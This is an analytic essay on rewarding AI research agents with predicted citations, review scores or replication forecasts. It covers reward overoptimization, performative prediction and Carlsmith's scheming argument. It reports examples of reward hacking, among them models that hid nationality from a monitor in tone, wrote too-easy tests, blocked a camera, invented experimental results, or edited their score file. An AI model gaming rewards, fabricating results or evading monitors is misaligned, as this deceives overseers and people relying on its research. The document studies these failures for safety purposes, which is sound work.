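*A New Replication Crisis*, an announcement from the economists' university, UC San Diego, gives their explanation that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results. If a journal accepts papers that are either very interesting or very reliable, interest and reliability will be negatively related among its published papers, even if they are unrelated among submissions. In that case, an agent's unfiltered drafts might show no such relationship, but a reward for predicted citations would still push the agent towards interesting claims without requiring them to be reliable.

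Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated that citations to 228 psychology papers fell by an average of 14% after their failure to replicate became public. A paper would have to start with about 114 citations a year for a 14% decline to cancel a lead of 16 citations a year. A predictor trained on citation totals would therefore learn little from these declines.

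Researchers cite papers for many purposes. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that researchers choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, and that this favours papers with novel, statistically significant results. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, said that citations reflect a source's usefulness rather than its quality.

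### Measures of credibility barely agree

Replication can't stand in for every kind of credibility either. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) combined SCORE's results on whether a claim replicates in new data, whether repeating the original analysis on the original data gives the same result (reproducibility), and whether other reasonable analyses of those data agree (robustness). The correlations between these measures were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. At least one is probably misleading, because the teams chose some claims for robustness tests partly based on whether they had been reproducible.

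The measures were even more weakly related to other possible signs of credibility. The median absolute correlation was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Fields ranked differently depending on the measure. Education had the highest estimated replicability (63%) and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%), though the intervals are wide.

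An agent trained to score well on one of these measures can't be expected to improve on the others, so a developer who rewards predicted citations would have to test separately whether the agent's findings are correct.

### Papers recognised late

Citation labels also depend on when someone counts the citations. Suppose a paper receives no citations for ten years and then 60 a year for five. It would be in Kale and colleagues' lowest level after ten years and in their second-highest after 15, when its average would be 20 citations a year.

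Late recognition seems to be rare. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, very few psychology articles become highly cited after the usual counting period. Late recognition should therefore cause few wrong labels overall, but those few could still matter a lot if a developer hopes the agent will find important ideas that other researchers have overlooked.

### Rating ideas before anyone has pursued them

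The tests so far used ideas that researchers had already turned into papers. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested ideas generated by a language model. Meta's Llama 3.3 proposed 100 ideas with access to papers from before June 2023 and 100 without access to any papers. Jiang searched 27,589 later papers for close matches to each idea. Each idea received the score of its best match, based 60% on citations and 40% on whether the paper appeared at a top conference. Ideas without a match scored zero.

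A second language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas from 1 to 10. It gave the two groups almost identical overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40, but the ideas based on papers scored 2.5 times as high on Jiang's measure. Among these ideas, later scores correlated at −0.29 with the model's novelty ratings and −0.22 with its impact ratings. Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that sound novel.

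The negative correlation with novelty is weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang acknowledges that the measure rewards conformity, because an original idea may resemble no later paper. Citations also seem to have had little influence on the scores, since the median for ideas based on papers was 0.403 and a match at a top conference is worth 0.4 by itself. The measure may therefore mostly record whether a similar paper appeared at a top conference.

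Training data could also have affected the result. The rating model dates from 2025 and may have been trained on many of the matching papers, which would make it rate similar ideas as less novel. Llama's training data extended to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang's example of a successful prediction matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023, so that method may have been in Llama's training data.

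The overall ratings, which are more relevant to a reward model, had no significant correlation with later scores in either group (−0.08 and −0.12). This is a reason to doubt that a model that succeeds on a test like Tong and colleagues' will also judge an agent's ideas well. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on that test, but it is a stronger model and was comparing real papers with large citation gaps, so the two results are compatible.

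*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts without requiring a large gap. In one task, models saw four papers from the same 2025 conference and predicted which would have the most citations that November, only months after publication. Across the citation tasks, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points when models could use tools to search older papers and their citation counts. The tools helped little in predicting which papers would win awards. The best of 11 models chose the correct award tier out of four for 33.6% of 122 papers, compared with 25% for random guessing.

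### The case for citations

Tong and colleagues argue that citations express the judgement of a whole research community. A biased reader can add or withhold only a few citations, and so has less influence than a biased reviewer, who can get a paper rejected. Another advantage is the amount of data, since Tong and colleagues could draw on 2.1 million papers. More readers and more data reduce random error, but they don't remove preferences that the community shares, such as a liking for fashionable topics.

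The judge learned from citations, but it also predicted which paper in a pair had the higher ICLR review score, with 88.5% accuracy. That test used only the top and bottom 10% of papers by rating, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, and Tong and colleagues didn't match the pairs by topic. The result is good evidence that the judge can tell papers reviewers loved from papers they disliked, but much weaker evidence that it can choose between two decent drafts.

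Citations may be a suitable target when a developer wants an agent to produce things other researchers use, such as datasets, software and general methods. A predictor could also help discard an agent's weakest ideas before anyone pays for experiments, since those ideas are likely to differ more from the rest than good ideas differ from each other.

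## What theory says an agent learns from a predicted outcome

The effect of using a predictor to discard an agent's weaker drafts is easy to calculate, so it makes a good baseline for judging what training on the same predictor might do.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Measure each draft's true quality and predicted quality in standard deviations from the average draft, and suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A draft with a predicted quality of $z$ then has an expected true quality of $rz$. If a developer asks for $N$ drafts and keeps the one with the highest prediction, its expected true quality is

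$$r \times \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_N)],$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_N$ are the drafts' predicted qualities. For $r = 0.5$, this gives:

| Drafts | Predicted quality of the chosen draft | True quality | Shortfall | Chance that it is worse than the average draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 3% |

The shortfall is the gap between the chosen draft's predicted and true quality. It is also the quality lost to the predictor's errors, since a perfect predictor would find drafts with true qualities of 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. A well-calibrated predictor would halve its scores and so avoid overestimating the chosen draft, but it would still choose the same one.

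Selection helps here, but the gain grows slowly with the number of drafts. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 only about doubles it. A correlation of 0.5 may also be optimistic. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, the average of five AI reviews would correlate at only about 0.20 with a human score, partly because human scores are noisy. At $r = 0.2$, the top-scoring of 100 drafts is half a standard deviation better than average.

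The same formula applies to qualities the predictor was never meant to measure. If predicted citations correlated at −0.1 with a finding's chance of replicating, the draft with the most predicted citations out of 100 would be a quarter of a standard deviation less replicable than average, and selecting from more drafts would lower replicability further.

In this model, though, more selection never lowers expected quality as long as the correlation is positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same result for a predictor whose score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If true quality falls while the score rises, the cause must be something other than this kind of noise.

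### Why training can do worse

The calculation assumes that predicted quality is related to true quality in the same way among winning drafts as among ordinary ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example where this assumption fails. A model produces three kinds of output, which could be papers, and the predictor's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature.

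| Kind of paper | Share of first drafts | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Among first drafts, the predictor's scores correlate strongly with true quality (0.88). A random draft has an average true quality of 0.74, and choosing the highest-scoring of four raises this to 0.84. But a set of 100 drafts contains at least one bad paper 87% of the time, so choosing the highest-scoring of 100 lowers the average to 0.47. Training that fully maximizes the score would produce only bad papers, with a true quality of 0.40.

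Training can also lead the agent to write papers unlike any first draft, for instance by making them a little longer with each update. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes more generally how strong optimization moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the predictor's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

An answer's length could be a good guide to its quality only within the range of lengths the predictor was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data always shows longer answers to be better, so it learns to score longer answers higher at any length. They report having seen optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

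### Causes and correlates

Some features of a paper help it succeed, and others are only correlated with success. A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect, so an agent that learns to use larger samples will do better research. Herzenstein and colleagues found that human papers with more detailed wording are also more likely to replicate, perhaps because careful researchers both run sound studies and describe them precisely. But an agent that learns to add detail to its descriptions does not change the study itself.

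Training a predictor on past papers doesn't favor causes over correlates, since both help it predict. Testing it on more past papers won't distinguish them either. To tell them apart, someone has to change one feature of a paper, keep the rest the same, and see whether the outcome changes.

GRPO can make this problem worse, because it learns only from differences between drafts for the same prompt. Suppose a predictor's score is 0.5 times a study's sample size plus 0.3 times its level of detail, both measured in standard deviations across published papers. The predictor gives more weight to sample size, which is the cause. But an agent can add detail more easily than it can run larger experiments, so its drafts might vary by one standard deviation in detail and by only 0.2 in sample size. The variance in their scores would then be 0.3² = 0.09 from detail and 0.1² = 0.01 from sample size.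 Detail would account for 90% of the variation that GRPO learns from.

A feature can cause one outcome but not another. A fashionable topic may cause a paper to get more citations, and if so, a citation predictor correctly rewards it. But the topic doesn't make the paper's claims true, so a developer who wanted sound research would get more fashionable research even if the predictor made no mistakes.

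### Experiments on overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can raise a predictor's score before true quality falls. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. I will call its score the true score.

One experiment used a large reward model to label 100,000 comparisons between a language model's answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. It then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, either by choosing the best of up to 60,000 answers or by reinforcement learning. The true score, given by the large reward model, rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

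Simple formulas fit these curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimized policies, a standard measure of how far a policy's outputs have shifted. (For the best of $N$ answers, the divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.) The true score is then

$$d(\alpha - \beta d)\ \text{ for the best of } N, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

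where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ the later damage. According to these formulas, the whole gain is gone at twice the distance of the peak when choosing the best answer, and at about 2.7 times that distance in reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. That is a bad sign for replication forecasts, because Chakravorti and colleagues had only 402 outcomes to train on. A penalty for drifting from the original policy, like the one in GRPO, worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

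*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ from the original policy, it grows roughly as

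$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

They proved this for an idealized model, then tested the dependence on $M$ with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating the scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score, though in some tests with noisy labels a plain logarithm fitted equally well.

Adding data therefore increases the gain very slowly. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. The 720,341 pairs of papers that Tong and colleagues used would support only about 1.4 times the gain from 1,000 pairs. The formula also implies that a developer with few labels should stop training early, because once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization adds no true quality and may reduce it.

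*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing an imperfect reward, unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With limited optimization, an imperfect reward can still improve on the present. The rise and fall in true quality is an experimental result, but the experiments used chatbot answers and took the "true" scores from another model, so applying the curves to research papers is an inference.

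### When forecasts change what they forecast

So far the predictor has stayed fixed while the agent changed. A developer could retrain the predictor on newer papers, but by then the agent may have written many of them, and the predictor's forecasts may have influenced which papers people read and cite.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that influence their own targets. In this theory, a predictor is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on that data doesn't change it, but it may still predict poorly what would have happened if it had not been used.

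Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows when retraining recovers the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast. His example is a video platform that gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, and a paper archive could do the same with predicted citations. Let $s$ be the citations a paper would get without any forecast, $\beta$ the extra citations that each forecast citation brings, and $\delta$ a penalty on large forecasts. Each retraining turns the old forecast $f_t$ into

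$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Suppose a good paper would get 10 citations without a forecast and a weak one 5, but the first predictor forecasts 0 for the good paper and 40 for the weak one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no penalty, the forecasts after three retrainings are 17.5 for the good paper and 13.75 for the weak one. They eventually settle at 20 and 10, with no effect left from the first predictor's mistake.

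With $\beta = 1.5$, the mistake grows instead. After three retrainings, the forecasts are 47.5 for the good paper and about 159 for the weak one. With a penalty of $\delta = 3$, they settle at 4 and 2. Both are far below the papers' actual citation counts, but they are in the right order, which is what GRPO needs.

Hardt's theorems are encouraging, but an AI scientist agent could easily violate their assumptions. The theorems allow the mix of papers to change, but every kind of paper must have been possible from the start, and there must be enough data on each. An agent under training may write papers unlike any earlier ones. Forecasts may also influence some papers more than others. If a paper worth 10 citations gets no boost from its forecast and one worth 8 gets $\beta = 0.5$, the forecasts settle at 10 and 16, which reverses the papers' order. The stable part of a citation count also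 includes everything that attracts citations without the predictor's help, such as fashion.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that when forecasts strongly influence what they predict, a single stable predictor may not exist or may be too hard to compute. Its main result is that algorithms still reach a form of stability if they keep updating and do nearly as well as the best fixed predictor in hindsight.

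A related problem arises if the literature fills with the agent's own papers. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that retraining a generative model on its own output converges if the generated share of the data is small enough. If agents wrote most new papers and chose which papers to cite by their forecast citation counts, a predictor could become more accurate while learning less about what human researchers find useful.

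### The natural selection of bad science

Scientists have worked under a similar reward for decades, since hiring depends partly on publications. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled the effects of this reward in *The natural selection of bad science*. They assume that laboratories are honest but use different methods, that other researchers copy the methods of laboratories that publish a lot, and that positive results are easier to publish than negative ones. In the model, methods get worse and the share of false discoveries rises, even though nobody tries to exploit the system. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

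This can happen when samples are small, for example. Suppose a laboratory can afford 1,000 participants, one in ten of its hypotheses is true, and it publishes only significant results.

| | 10 studies of 100 people | 50 studies of 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a real effect | 80% | 24% |
| True discoveries | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| False discoveries | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Publications | 1.25 | 3.45 |
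| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 65% |

The laboratory with small studies publishes almost three times as much, so more people copy its methods. The 24% is also realistic, since Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011 and found that average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no improvement over time. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a separate model by Higginson and Munafò in which the most successful research groups run studies with a power of only 10% to 40%.

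The evidence on power fits the model but doesn't prove it, since small studies may persist for other reasons. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) corrected a coding error that had kept every laboratory's replication rate at its starting value, and report that their conclusions still hold. The model's result depends on what journals accept. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* notes that more journals now publish negative results, and some accept papers based on the research plan, before anyone knows the results.

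GRPO has the model's three ingredients: drafts vary, some earn more reward, and the updated policy inherits the features of those that do. This cycle also repeats much faster in GRPO than in academic careers. An agent rewarded with predicted acceptance could therefore drift towards small, cheap experiments without any intention to deceive. A predictor that penalized small samples would remove this incentive, but not incentives to use other weak methods that it fails to detect.

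### Three goals that earn the same reward

A predicted reward arrives when the rollout ends, so the paper's later effects count only if the forecast includes them. Suppose an agent promises in its paper to support its software for five years, and keeping that promise would bring 100 citations. If the promise raises the forecast by 30 citations, the agent gets the reward for those 30 whether or not it later provides the support.

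An agent trained this way might end up aiming for high scores from this predictor, for sound research, or for later acceptance and citations. In training, all three goals can lead to the same behaviour. If one draft reports a careful experiment and another contains an obvious bug, the careful draft will probably get the higher score, be sounder, and attract more citations. GRPO reinforces the careful draft whatever the agent's reason for writing it.

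The goals would come apart when the agent is in use:

| Situation | Aims for a high score | Aims for sound research | Aims for acceptance and citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds an error that the predictor would miss | Leaves it in | Corrects it | Corrects it if readers would notice |
| It could cite its own weak papers | Does so only if the score rises | Doesn't | Does |
| It could lobby reviewers | Has no reason to | Has no reason to | Does |
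| It could edit the file that holds its score | Does | Has no reason to | Has no reason to |

Training can distinguish the goals only through drafts on which they disagree, and on those drafts the reward always favours getting a high score from the predictor. How often the goals disagree depends on the predictor's errors. When only one of two drafts would replicate, a typical entry in the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge would score the wrong one higher about a third of the time.

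That is an argument about incentives, and a low reward for one goal doesn't prove that training will produce another. The agent may not have a goal at all. It may just acquire habits that tend to score well, such as reporting many comparisons, without representing either the predictor or what later happens to its papers.

### Goals that extend beyond training rewards

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether a model could acquire goals about things further in the future than its training rewards cover. He defines the episode as the period over which an action's consequences can affect the model's updates, and a beyond-episode goal as a goal about anything later. If an agent takes 15 hours to write a paper and then receives a predicted citation rank, the episode ends at about that point, so a goal of being cited in five years is a beyond-episode goal.

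Forecasts complicate this definition. Carlsmith notes that a perfect forecast of an action's consequences would produce the same updates as the consequences themselves, but before those consequences happen. He still counts only consequences that have actually happened, but observes that accurate forecasts are one way short episodes could produce a model with long-term goals.

Carlsmith's main reason to expect such goals is that goals don't naturally come with time limits. A model trained to solve a problem in five minutes may learn the goal of solving the problem, with no deadline. He also imagines an AI scientist that understands its own training and gradually acquires the goal of understanding as much about the universe as it can. It might then behave well in training to protect this goal from modification and gain power later, which he calls scheming.

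Rewarding a model for its predicted long-term results could make beyond-episode goals more likely, because it directs the model's reasoning towards the distant future. Forecasts are also cruder than results. Carlsmith describes a supervisor who can tell that a model's plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but can't tell whether it will also do a lot of harm. A reward based on forecast citations would be the same for an agent that wants to produce useful methods and one that wants influence over a field, if both write papers with the same expected citations.

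The main objection, which Carlsmith discusses, is that training never directly rewards a beyond-episode goal and penalizes it whenever it reduces reward within the episode. An agent that spent its 15 hours persuading other laboratories to take up its problem might do more for science in the long run, but it would produce a worse paper and get a lower score. Developers could create many such choices and train against the long-term option. Carlsmith replies that this works best before a model understands its training, since a model that understands it could choose the short-term option for strategic reasons. He offers only arguments here and doesn't claim to have shown that training produces beyond-episode goals.

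### Rewarding foresight instead of results

If forecasts have so many weaknesses, it may seem better to wait for real results whenever possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that rewarding a forecast can be safer. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn long strategies that nobody understands. MONA rewards each step $a$, taken in situation $s$, only with

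$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

Suppose an agent chooses a baseline for its new method to beat, runs the comparison, and then writes the paper. If a predictor scores only the finished paper, ordinary reinforcement learning also reinforces the choice of a weak baseline, because a weak baseline makes the result look better. MONA would reward the choice of baseline separately, according to whether it looked like part of a good study, and the paper's score wouldn't affect that reward. Rewarding the finished paper with a forecast therefore differs from MONA, even though both use foresight.

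Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three small tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.
- A language model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. In this artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. MONA didn't.
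- In a simple grid world, an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. In results that Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined, a neural network did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

In the loan task, the cheating returned when approval was based on having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and observing the result. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval can come from people, models or prediction markets, but shouldn't depend on the actual consequences of the agent's action. They also warn that a powerful predictor can encourage cheating by forecasting too accurately. For example, traders in a market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. Likewise, a predictor that correctly forecasts that reviewers will miss a flaw will reward the agent for the flawed work.

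In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection to rewarding foresight, which is that the model's own output can distort the forecast. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings given by simulated customers immediately after the conversation. Satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell, as the chatbots learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and true value improved.

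An outcome predictor that reads an agent's paper is in much the same position as those customers. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback on outcomes encourages cheating over several steps, and that developers should deal with misleading individual outputs by other means, such as better oversight. Both sides have supporting experiments, but on different problems. MONA does nothing to stop an agent from inventing a result in a single step if the overseer can't tell. Real outcomes would expose some invented results, but citations and replications arrive years too late.

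MONA may also reduce performance, because an agent gets no credit for a good idea that its overseer doesn't recognize. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid world with one that had learned from examples. The agent never cheated, but in the best run it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes the failures to too little learning, and his runs were short, with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

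## Agents trained on predicted review scores and citations

Several teams have trained language models to write papers or propose ideas, using predictions of other researchers' opinions as the reward. In every case, the trained model's output got better ratings than the starting model's. Whether the research improved is much less certain, because language models did most of the rating and hardly anyone carried out the ideas.

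### Papers written for a simulated reviewer

The earliest of these models is CycleResearcher, which Weng and colleagues trained in 2024 with CycleReviewer's scores as the reward. They first trained it to imitate 12,696 accepted machine-learning papers. It takes a list of references with their abstracts and writes a complete paper. To save time, they had the model make up its experimental results.

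One round of reward training goes as follows.

1. The policy receives the reference list of a recent paper and writes three papers from it.
2. CycleReviewer scores each paper.
3. The highest-scoring paper becomes the winner, $y_w$, and the lowest-scoring one the loser, $y_l$. The algorithm ignores the third.
4. An update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

The update reduces a loss called SimPO:

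$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $x$ is the reference list, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes paper $y$, $|y|$ is the paper's length in tokens (words or parts of words), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The loss is small when the policy gives the winner a clearly higher average log-probability per token than the loser.

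This formula depends on which of two papers CycleReviewer scored higher, but not on the size of the gap. A pair scoring 5.4 and 5.3 counts as much as a pair scoring 7 and 3, so the policy can learn from differences too small to be meaningful, as it can in GRPO. Weng and colleagues also add a term that keeps the policy imitating text. Without it, the policy repeated itself and its average score fell to 4.91.

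| Papers | Average score from CycleReviewer | Share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers that conferences accepted | 5.69 | – |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 30% |
| CycleResearcher (12 billion parameters) | 5.36 | 35% |
| The same model before reward training | 5.12 | 30% |
| The AI Scientist, 2024 version | 4.31 | 0% |

The model scored nearly as high as the preprints before reward training, which added only 0.24 points. A version ten times as large scored lower, at 5.15. The comparison with preprints also favours CycleResearcher, because only CycleResearcher was trained on this reviewer's scores.

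Three experts on language processing then rated papers from CycleResearcher and The AI Scientist under ICLR's guidelines. For each CycleResearcher paper, Weng and colleagues generated 100 candidates and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. CycleReviewer gives papers chosen this way an average of 7.02, far above its average for accepted human papers, but the experts gave them 4.8. Human reviewers gave ICLR 2024 submissions an average of 5.5 and accepted papers 6.4.

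Choosing the best of 100 papers normally leads to some drop, because it favours papers the predictor happens to overrate. But the raters' score of 4.8 is also lower than the 5.36 CycleReviewer gives to unselected papers, so selection can't explain the whole gap. CycleReviewer probably overrates CycleResearcher's papers in general, though three raters are too few to measure by how much.

The experts preferred CycleResearcher's papers to those of The AI Scientist, which scored 3.6. That comparison is unfair to The AI Scientist, which runs its experiments and has to report the actual results. CycleResearcher could make up any result, and the experts read only the main text. The experts also didn't rate any papers CycleResearcher wrote before reward training, so their scores can't show whether the reward helped.

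*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an automated reviewer that reads only the paper also could not tell if an agent had fabricated all its supporting experiments. It recommends reviewers that examine the code and data as well. CycleReviewer's reward could not have taught the policy to do honest experiments, because no draft contained any.

### Ideas that win a tournament

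Tong and colleagues avoided invented results by training their policy, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas only. Each prompt is the title and abstract of one of 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025, and the policy proposes follow-up ideas. A small version of Scientific Judge, their citation predictor, then compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

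Suppose the policy proposes ideas A, B, C and D. The judge prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, and C to D, which suggests the order A, B, C, D. But it also prefers D to A.

| Idea | Wins against | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if A had beaten D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2/3 | +1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 2/3 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1/3 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| D | A | 1/3 | −1.00 | −1.34 |

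One inconsistent verdict out of six changes all four advantages, including those of B and C, which weren't in that comparison. The policy no longer learns to prefer A to B or C to D, but it still learns to prefer the top two ideas to the bottom two, so the tournament limits the effect of a single mistake.

Tong and colleagues had the trained policy and the starting model each propose an idea for 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which idea had the higher potential impact. The trained policy won 81.5% of the time. It did slightly better on 200 papers that appeared after the training period.

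As a control, Tong and colleagues trained the same policy again but replaced Scientific Judge with its base language model, which had not been trained on citations.

| Reward model | Wins over the starting model, papers from January to July 2025 | Papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

If training had no effect, the policy would win 50% of the time. Using the untrained judge as the reward raised the win rate by 23 points, compared with 31.5 points for Scientific Judge. On the later papers, the gains were 20.5 and 33 points, respectively. Between three-fifths and three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on citation data, and could have come from the policy learning what language models generally like in an idea.

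Citation training added 8.5 points on the earlier papers, about two standard errors, and 12.5 points on the later ones, about three, so chance is an unlikely explanation for both. The untrained judge also had some ability to predict citations. It picked the more cited of two papers in both presentation orders 58% of the time, so some of what it rewarded may attract citations.

Part of the improvement may lie in presentation. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the policy's reasoning includes brainstorming a title and listing what the abstract must contain. They also compared the policy's ideas with those of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which also served as the judges. The policy's average win rate against these models rose from 30.3% to 54.2%. The policy, which has 30 billion parameters, may have learned to produce better ideas than much stronger models, or it may have learned to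 write the kind of idea that such models pick as judges. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas.

### Ideas with a high predicted citation level

Kale and colleagues trained a policy on the predicted citation level of each idea. The policy first learned to imitate the ideas in about 35,000 real papers, given only each paper's research goal. Then it proposed four ideas per goal, and the reward model assigned each to one of its five citation levels, worth 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5 points. Kale and colleagues used different papers to train the reward model and the policy, so that the policy couldn't earn high rewards by reproducing papers the reward model had memorized.

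They tested the result on another 7,472 goals. For each goal, they gave three OpenAI models the goal, the real paper's idea and the generated idea, and had each model judge whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the paper's.

| Judge | Starting model | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
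| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority of the three | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three judges rated the reward-trained policy highest, but the size of its advantage depended on the judge. GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, rejected four-fifths of the trained policy's ideas.

The majority figures are almost the same as GPT-4o's, because GPT-4.1 accepts most ideas and GPT-5.1 rejects nearly all of them, which usually leaves GPT-4o with the deciding vote. The apparent finding that imitation made ideas worse comes from GPT-4o alone, and the other two judges' votes showed an improvement.

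Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more credit when the real idea was highly cited. The published values are lower than the score's formula allows for that many successes, so the simple percentages are safer to rely on.

The study has no control like the one with the untrained judge, so it can't show how much of the improvement depends on citations and how much comes from a style that language models favour. Kale and colleagues observe that the trained policy's ideas are more specific, with named components and clearer steps. One example, about detecting fake faces, contains six invented abbreviations for a new architecture and its training tasks. It also states that the architecture achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built it. The starting model's idea made no such claim.

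The reward model was trained on descriptions that were supposed to leave out results, so it had little chance to learn how to treat invented results. A specific idea can be more useful than a vague one, but a language model can also add components and abbreviations without improving the idea.

### One researcher's taste, in neutral prose

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, tried to prevent this kind of gain from wording. Their reward predicts how much one particular researcher will like an idea, instead of how a whole field will receive it. Two researchers who had or were working towards doctorates and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each rated 2,000 ideas for 400 real research requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used each reward model to train its own policy.

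Before the reward model reads an idea, another language model rewrites it in neutral prose, removing promotional language and unsupported certainty but keeping the scientific content. The policy then gains nothing from persuasive wording, provided that the rewriting works. A quality judge, also a language model, reads the idea as well. The reward is

$$R = T - \sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{4-q_i}{4} - F - L.$$

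Here $T$ is the predicted taste score. The quality judge gives the idea five marks from 0 to 4, $q_1$ to $q_5$, and a low mark deducts up to one point. An idea gets low marks if it misrepresents earlier work or presents hoped-for results as facts, repeats existing work, would be hard to carry out, would matter little if it succeeded, or has parts that don't fit together. $F$ and $L$ are penalties for the wrong format and excessive length.

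Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.6, but the quality judge deducts 0.5 for an unsupported claim and 0.25 for repeating earlier work. The idea is also 500 characters over the 2,000-character limit, which lowers the score by another 0.5. Its reward is 3.35, less than that of a plainer idea with a taste score of 4.0 and no penalties.

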